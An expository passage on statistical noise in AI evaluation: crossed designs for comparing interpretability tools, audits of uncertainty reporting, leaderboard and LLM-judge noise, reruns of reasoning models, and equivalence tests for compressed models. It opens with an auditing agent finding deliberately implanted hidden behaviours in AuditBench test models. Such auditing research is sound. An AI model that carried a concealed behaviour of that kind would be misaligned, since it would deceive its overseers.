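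The effect of a tool also depended on the behaviour being tested. With transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program, the agent recognised a model that deferred too much to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them. For a behaviour involving animal welfare, the transcripts reduced successes from 60 runs to 37. Overall, they lowered the success rate slightly, from 35.5% to 30.9%, so testing either behaviour alone would have been misleading.

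### A crossed design

In a crossed design, the tester runs every tool on every test model and every prompt set, with several seeds for any tool that uses randomness. Each combination of test model, prompt set and seed is a cell. The tester subtracts tool A's score from tool B's within each cell, then averages the differences.

An SAE has to be trained separately on each test model, and reusing seed 7 on another model wouldn't produce the same SAE. Each test model therefore has its own set of seeds. With *M* test models, *P* prompt sets and *S* seeds per model, a simple formula for the variance of the average difference is

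**σ²_model / *M* + σ²_prompt / *P* + σ²_seed / (*MS*) + σ²_rest / (*MPS*).**

Here σ²_model measures how much B's advantage varies between test models, not how much the models vary in difficulty. The prompt and seed terms likewise measure how much B's advantage varies between prompts and between seeds, and the last term covers the remaining variation.

Suppose the four standard deviations are 10, 4, 6 and 8 points. Every design in this table has 48 cells:

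| Test models | Prompt sets | Seeds per model | Standard error of B − A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 7.6 points |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 5.8 points |
| 12 | 4 | 1 | 4.1 points |
| 24 | 2 | 1 | 3.9 points |

Using 600 seeds per model instead of six in the first design would lower its standard error only to 7.4 points. Adding test models usually takes more resources than adding seeds, but here it reduces the error far more. One seed per model is enough to estimate the average, though the tester needs at least two on some models to estimate how much of the noise comes from the tool.

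To generalize to new test models on the same prompts, the tester should average the differences within each model, then calculate the paired standard error across models. To generalize to new prompts as well, the tester can use a bootstrap that resamples both test models and prompt sets, much as Sellam and colleagues resampled both training seeds and occupations.

Test models can also come in groups. The 56 models in *AuditBench* cover only 14 behaviours and four combinations of training methods, so there are 14 independent units for a claim about new behaviours and at most four for a claim about new training methods.

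### Sharing activations when seeds don't match

Giving two different tools the same seed may not pair any of their random choices. Two SAEs with dictionaries of different sizes can't share initial weights, as with Reveron-Fonseca's agents. If one tool is an SAE and the other is a circuit-discovery tool, the seed might determine the SAE's initial weights and the other tool's input noise. Some tools use no random numbers.

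Using the same seed to select the same 1,000 feature numbers from two SAEs doesn't compare them on the same concepts, because feature 17 in one SAE has no particular connection to feature 17 in the other.

Activations come from the target model rather than the tool, so the tester can run the target once, save its activations and give them to both tools. If the hidden behaviour leaves only a faint trace on certain prompts, both tools receive the same faint trace.

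Suppose the choice of activations contributes a standard deviation of 4 points to each tool's score, and the tool's own random seed contributes 3. If the activations affect both tools equally, testing both on the same activations lowers the standard deviation of the difference in scores from 7.1 points to 4.2. Using the same seed number for both tools as well would not lower it further if the seed affects them in unrelated ways.

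In that case, the tester has no reason to match A's first copy with B's first copy. The tester can train several copies of each tool, score them all on the same activations, average the scores for each tool, and subtract one average from the other.

Sharing the seed is still worth trying when comparing similar tools. Chanin's four variants were a favourable case because they had dictionaries of the same size and used the same three seeds. But on nine of the 34 metrics, a different variant ranked first with each seed. Random rankings would do this 38% of the time, so this isn't evidence that sharing seeds made the rankings worse, though it suggests that sharing them didn't make those rankings reliable.

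## How many published comparisons are within noise

People who call a published comparison "within noise" may mean any of four things:

| Finding | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty reported | The paper gives no test or margin of error | "A scored 69% and B scored 73%" |
| Not significant | The gap is less than 1.96 standard errors | A 3-point gap with a standard error of 2 points |
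| Too few prompts for reliable detection | A test of this size would often miss a true gap as large as the measured one, because the gap is less than 2.80 standard errors | A 5-point gap with a standard error of 2 points |
| No real difference | The interval for the gap excludes every difference large enough to matter | An interval from −0.8 to 1.2 points, when only gaps of 2 points matter |

The first finding doesn't imply any of the others. If one model solves 90% of 500 prompts and another solves 60%, the gap is significant even if the paper has no error bars. The 5-point gap in the table is significant too, although a repeat of the same test would miss a true gap of that size about 30% of the time.

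### How many papers report any uncertainty

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at six leading conferences. A keyword search and AI screening narrowed 46,114 articles to 522, and 29 experts read those to choose the final set. Only 16.0% of the 445 papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This figure is approximate because two reviewers who independently coded 46 of the papers agreed only moderately across the questions.

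The researchers' web summary, *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), adds that without tests many "wins" could be due to chance. The review didn't recalculate any comparisons to find out whether they were. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, notes that the 16% doesn't imply that all the reported differences are noise, only that many comparisons lack the analysis a strong claim would need.

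Two other reviews found higher rates in different groups of papers. *Awes, Laws, and Flaws From Today's LLM Research* (De Wynter, 2024) used GPT-4o to label over 2,000 works, chosen largely by citation count. When de Wynter checked 100 papers per question by hand, the labels were right about 92% of the time. In the audit of papers that use AI judges, Anand found 227 that compared systems this way. A person who coded 30 papers without seeing the automatic labels agreed with them 88% of the time.

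| Review | Papers | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | 445 that introduced benchmarks, 2018–2024 | Uncertainty estimates or tests used to compare results | 16% |
| de Wynter | Those claiming state-of-the-art results, up to June 2024 | Statistical tests | About 25% |
| Anand | 227 that compared systems with an AI judge, 2024–2026 | Any interval, standard deviation or test | 46% |

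The reviews covered different kinds of papers and counted different things, so the rising numbers don't show that practice has improved. De Wynter found that statistical tests became less common between 2023 and 2024 among papers claiming state-of-the-art results.

Anand also checked whether the papers reported the details a reader needs to judge the noise. About 91% named the judge model and 70% gave the number of prompts, but only 20% said whether the evaluation had been repeated and 16% controlled for the order of the answers. About a third left out either the judge or the number of prompts, so readers could not estimate the noise from the published information.

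Researchers have worried about this since before chatbots became popular. According to Anand, Card and colleagues showed in 2020 that common experiments in language processing were too small to support the effects reported.

### Leaderboard gaps that need more prompts

Kotawala had the results for individual prompts, so the analysis could take pairing into account. The first data set covers five open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four tasks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. The five models form ten pairs on each task, which gives 40 comparisons in total. In 11 of the 40, the task had too few prompts to detect a gap of the measured size with 80% power.

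| Gap between the two models | Pairs | Pairs with too few prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 point | 3 | 3 |
| 1 to 2 points | 4 | 4 |
| 2 to 5 points | 10 | 4 |
| More than 5 points | 23 | 0 |

The number of non-significant gaps is smaller. Of the seven gaps under 2 points, six weren't significant by any of the four tests that Kotawala tried, and the seventh is the HellaSwag pair with a p-value of 0.049. The figures for the larger gaps imply that between one and four of those weren't significant either. So by the standard McNemar test, 7 to 10 of the 40 gaps weren't significant. (If a reader wants to draw conclusions from all 40 at once, the Bonferroni correction raises the number with too few prompts from 11 to 14.)

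The second data set covers the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions. The table converts Kotawala's figures for neighbouring models into z-scores. A z-score below 2.80, shown in bold, means the comparison had too few prompts, and one below 1.96 isn't significant.

| Ranks compared | Gap (points) | z, with independent questions | z, with questions grouped by subject |
|---|---|---|---|
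| 1 and 2 | 1.18 | 7.5 | 6.4 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.73 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.10 | **1.7** | **1.5** |
| 4 and 5 | 6.61 | 14.8 | **2.6** |
| 5 and 6 | 1.88 | 4.0 | **1.6** |
| 6 and 7 | 0.08 | **below 0.4** | **below 0.1** |
| 7 and 8 | 0.91 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 8 and 9 | 0.86 | **2.7** | **2.0** |
| 9 and 10 | 0.22 | **below 0.6** | **below 0.4** |

With independent questions, four of the nine pairs have too few prompts, but only three gaps aren't significant. The gap between the eighth and ninth models has a p-value of about 0.007.

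Grouping the questions by subject raises the number of pairs with too few prompts to six. One of the two added pairs has the largest gap in the table, 6.61 points. It has too few prompts because the fourth model's advantage comes mostly from certain subjects. When Kotawala redrew the 14 subjects at random, the count was five or six in 99.9% of redraws. Other ways of grouping the questions gave counts between five and nine. These higher counts apply only to claims about new subjects.

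Adjacent models in a ranking are also the hardest to separate, because sorting by score puts the closest scores side by side. The first and tenth models, by contrast, differ by 13.6 points. Four out of nine is a reason for caution about adjacent ranks, but it probably overstates how often two random models would be too close to separate.

### Improvements smaller than the noise from judging

Anand also collected the main improvement claimed in each paper, which gave 157 usable comparisons. Of these, 60 used scores that convert to a 0–5 scale and 53 used win rates. The analysis leaves out the other 44, which used scales that Anand couldn't convert.

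The next step was to compare these improvements with the noise thresholds from the judging experiment. Roughly speaking, an improvement below its threshold wouldn't be statistically significant.

The comparison is closest for MT-Bench, because Anand measured the noise on that benchmark. The 17 improvements on MT-Bench had a median of 0.17 points on the 0–5 scale, or about 0.3 on the benchmark's 1–10 scale. All 17 fell below the threshold of 0.54 for one judge and 80 prompts.

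That result depends on what the papers were claiming. The threshold counts one judge's particular liking for a system as noise, which is right for a claim about the quality of the answers in general. For the narrower claim that this judge prefers B's answers, Anand's variances give a threshold of about 0.26. The median improvement is still below that, but some of the 17 might exceed it. The threshold is probably also too high for comparing a method with its own baseline, as it is for other close variants.

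Of the 53 win-rate improvements, 37 (70%) were below the threshold for one judge and 27 (51%) were below the threshold for two. The median claimed improvement was 7.0 points, while the threshold with one judge and 500 prompts is about 10. These thresholds come from the small pairwise experiment, so they may not apply well to the published comparisons.

Anand estimates that 60% to 73% of all 60 score-based improvements were below the noise, and describes this as an upper bound for three reasons:

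- Most of the improvements came from one-off tests whose noise Anand never measured.
- Papers usually use more than the 30 prompts in the main experiment.
- The general scoring instructions in that experiment separated systems less well than MT-Bench's own instructions did.

Correcting for any of these would lower the share. The count of 17 out of 17 is therefore better evidence than the pooled percentages, though it covers only one benchmark.

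Anand also suggests that well-documented claims hold up better. Among papers that named both the judge and the number of prompts, 40% of improvements (14 of 35) exceeded the MT-Bench threshold, compared with 24% (6 of 25) among the rest. But this difference has a p-value of about 0.2, so it could easily be due to chance.

### Testing reasoning models again

Rerunning the models gives more direct evidence than comparing a published gap with a threshold from another experiment. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested published models on six mathematics benchmarks with standardised software and hardware. They averaged ten runs on each of the three smallest benchmarks, which have 30 or 40 problems, and three runs on each of the others.

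Several of the models are versions of the same small model, R1-Distill-1.5B, trained further with reinforcement learning. The table shows some of their scores, with the standard deviation between runs after the ± sign.

| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B (starting point) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | 85.1 ± 0.8 |
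| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | 86.6 ± 1.9 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 87.9 ± 1.2 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |

The Open-RS developers reported gains of 10% to 15% on several benchmarks, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. They judged that DeepScaleR was the only model trained from R1-Distill-1.5B that improved robustly across benchmarks.

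Other gains held up. Reinforcement learning raised the score of the base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 51.7% to 73.5% on MATH500. Fine-tuning on reasoning written by larger models also consistently improved results, including on AIME'25. The study therefore doesn't support the claim that recent progress in reasoning was noise.

With a standard deviation of 4.8 points per run, two single runs on AIME would have to differ by about 13 points for the difference to be significant, even for a claim about only those 30 problems. Averages of ten runs are much more precise. STILL-3's gain of 6.0 points on AIME'24 has a standard error of about 2.3 points, calculated from the published spreads, which gives a z-score of 2.6. On AIME'25 its z-score is only 0.7.

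Hochlehnert and colleagues list STILL-3 among the models with no significant improvement. That may be fair given how many models and benchmarks they tested, but one of their charts compares average gains with the spread of the starting model's individual runs. This comparison is too strict, because an average of ten runs varies less than a single run. STILL-3 may well be better than its starting model on the 30 problems from AIME'24 without being better on AIME problems in general.

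Differences in evaluation software can also create apparent gains. S1.1-7B scored 22.2% on AIME'24 with one program and 17.7% with another. A developer who tests a new model with the first program and copies the baseline's score from a paper that used the second could report a 4.5-point improvement even if the two models were identical.

These tests used one trained model per method, so they don't measure training noise. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, reports a standard deviation of about 5 points between training runs. With that much noise, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds, a 3-point gain 44, and a 2-point gain about 99. These figures match the usual formula for the number of unpaired runs needed per method at 80% power. If sharing seeds gave a correlation of 0.5 between the methods' scores, half as many would be enough. The standard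 deviation comes from one project and could be very different elsewhere.

### Claims that nothing changed

Some papers claim that a change made no difference, and developers often say this about compressed models. A non-significant result isn't enough to support such a claim, just as it isn't enough to show that a safety intervention has no effect on usefulness.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, uses an equivalence test instead, which checks that the whole 90% interval for the gap lies within a margin chosen in advance, such as 2 points either side of zero. If the true gap is zero, the number of prompts needed for 80% power is

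**N = 6.18 × (share of prompts that only one model solves) / margin².**

If only one model succeeds on 12% of prompts, as in the earlier 500-prompt example, a 2-point margin requires 1,855 prompts.

Singh applied the test to 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The older ones come from models that volunteers compressed, and the newer ones from a company's releases.

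| Result | Older models (1,398 comparisons) | Newer models (309 comparisons) |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent within 2 points | 4.9% | 17.2% |
| Significantly different | 26.5% | 6.1% |
| Neither | 69.2% | 77.7% |

(The columns add up to slightly more than 100% because a few gaps were both significant and reliably smaller than 2 points.) Most of the comparisons were too small to show either a difference or the lack of one. Identical scores also don't show that two models behave the same. In 145 comparisons the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of those the two models solved different sets of prompts.

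Singh also audited 16 claims of equivalence from papers, model descriptions and company documentation. The main problem was missing information. None of the claims stated a margin in advance, none came with per-prompt results for the relevant tasks, and five gave too little information to assess. Of the other 11, ten had enough prompts for a 2-point margin, based on how often similar models disagree. The last had 1,838 prompts and needed an estimated 2,010, assuming the models disagreed on 13.0% of prompts. If they disagreed on 11.9%, 1,838 would be enough.

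Even a paired comparison can depend on which random sample it uses. Singh compared GPTQ and AWQ, two compression methods that use a sample of text to decide how to compress a model. Both methods were run on the same five random samples. In five of eight combinations of model and benchmark, the better method changed from one sample to another, so a comparison using only one sample could have favored either method.

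### What two totals leave out

Most papers publish only each model's total score. If A solves 69% of 500 prompts and B solves 73%, the totals show that B solved 20 more prompts than A, but they don't show how many prompts only one of them solved. Calling that number *D*, the z-score is

**z = 20 / √(*D* − 20²/500).**

| Assumption about the results | *D* | z |
|---|---|---|
| B solves everything that A solves | 20 | 4.6 |
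| The results in the earlier 500-prompt example | 60 | 2.6 |
| Wang's rule of thumb for the variance | about 104 | 2.0 |
| The models' results are independent | about 206 | 1.4 |
| The models overlap as little as possible | 290 | 1.2 |

The same two totals can therefore come from very strong or very weak evidence. Wang's rule puts this gap almost exactly on the threshold of 1.96, so the rule can't settle the question either.

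The two models' total scores are sometimes enough to tell whether a difference is significant. With 500 prompts and an average accuracy of 71%, a lead of five prompts or fewer (1 point) can't be significant in an exact McNemar test, regardless of which prompts each model got right. A lead of 36 or more (7.2 points) is always significant. For leads in between, it depends on how many prompts only one of the models got right. On AIME's 30 problems, a lead of five is 17 points, and even that can't be significant in this test if each model is run once.

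Auditors who have only total scores often assume independence, which makes published results look noisier than they are. For the median pair among Kotawala's 40 leaderboard pairs, the unpaired formula required about 2.15 times as many prompts as the paired formula.

*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI* (2025) deals with the problem by estimating how closely the compared methods agree. For more than 86% of classification papers at a 2023 medical imaging conference, it estimated a greater than 5% chance that the top method wasn't really better than the runner-up. The same was true of more than 53% of papers on segmentation, which means outlining structures in an image. These percentages count a claim with a 6% chance of being false the same as one with a 50% chance, so they don't show what share of the claims were false.

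### Selective publication and missing fields

All these audits examine results that someone chose to publish. *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez et al., 2024) describes 44 ways to make results look better than they are. For example, researchers can leave out benchmarks where their model lost, or train with many seeds and report only the best result. In one case, picking the best of 10,000 seeds produced a spurious gain of 1.82% on ImageNet, an image benchmark. The paper doesn't estimate how common these practices are.

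If researchers publish only significant wins, an audit will find that every published result is significant, even if many are false. Suppose they try 1,000 new methods, of which 100 are 3 points better than the baseline and 900 are no better. With 28% power, the figure for a 3-point gap on 500 prompts, they will get about 28 significant wins from the better methods and 22 from the others, so nearly half of the published wins will be false. Raising the power to 80% would reduce the false share to about 22%.

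The samples also aren't random selections of published AI comparisons. They include highly cited papers, small open-weight models, mathematics benchmarks and compression claims, so averaging their percentages wouldn't give a meaningful figure for the whole field.

The evidence is even less direct for safety interventions and interpretability tools. About 8% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed concern alignment, but the 16% figure covers all the benchmarks. Kaur found in a power analysis that several safety test suites are too small to detect a halving of a 1% failure rate, which doesn't show how many published safety results are noise. Chanin found that noise outweighs design differences on most autoencoder metrics. This is a good reason to doubt small gains on those metrics, but Chanin didn't count the papers that relied on such gains. Counting them would require results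 for individual prompts, scenarios or trained tools from a broad sample of studies.

### What authors should publish

For a right-or-wrong test with independent prompts, two extra numbers would be enough to check significance: how many prompts only A solved, and how many only B solved. Other checks need more detail. A paper that compares two variants should include:

1. **Individual results.** Give every variant's score on every prompt and repeat, labelled with the prompt's identifier, any group it belongs to (such as a passage or scenario), the seed and the training run.
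2. **The paired result.** Report the gap, its standard error and its interval, along with the two counts above if the scores are right or wrong.
3. **The claim and the sample.** Say whether the claim covers these prompts, similar prompts or a training method, and how many prompts, answers, training runs and judges support it.
4. **The smallest difference that matters.** Choose it before the test and report the minimum detectable effect. A claim of no difference also needs an equivalence test.
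5. **Everything tried.** List the variants, checkpoints, seeds and benchmarks tested, including those with poor results, and explain how the reported ones were chosen.
6. **The set-up.** Give the model and judge versions, sampling settings, time limits and scoring program. In one of Singh's tests, changing only how the program extracted answers moved a model's accuracy from 23.2% to 56.6%.

The first item matters most, because other researchers can use it to recalculate the second and to try different ways of grouping the prompts. Singh estimates that the results for a benchmark with a few thousand prompts take up only a few megabytes. If the prompts must stay private, authors can replace them with arbitrary identifiers and still publish the scores.
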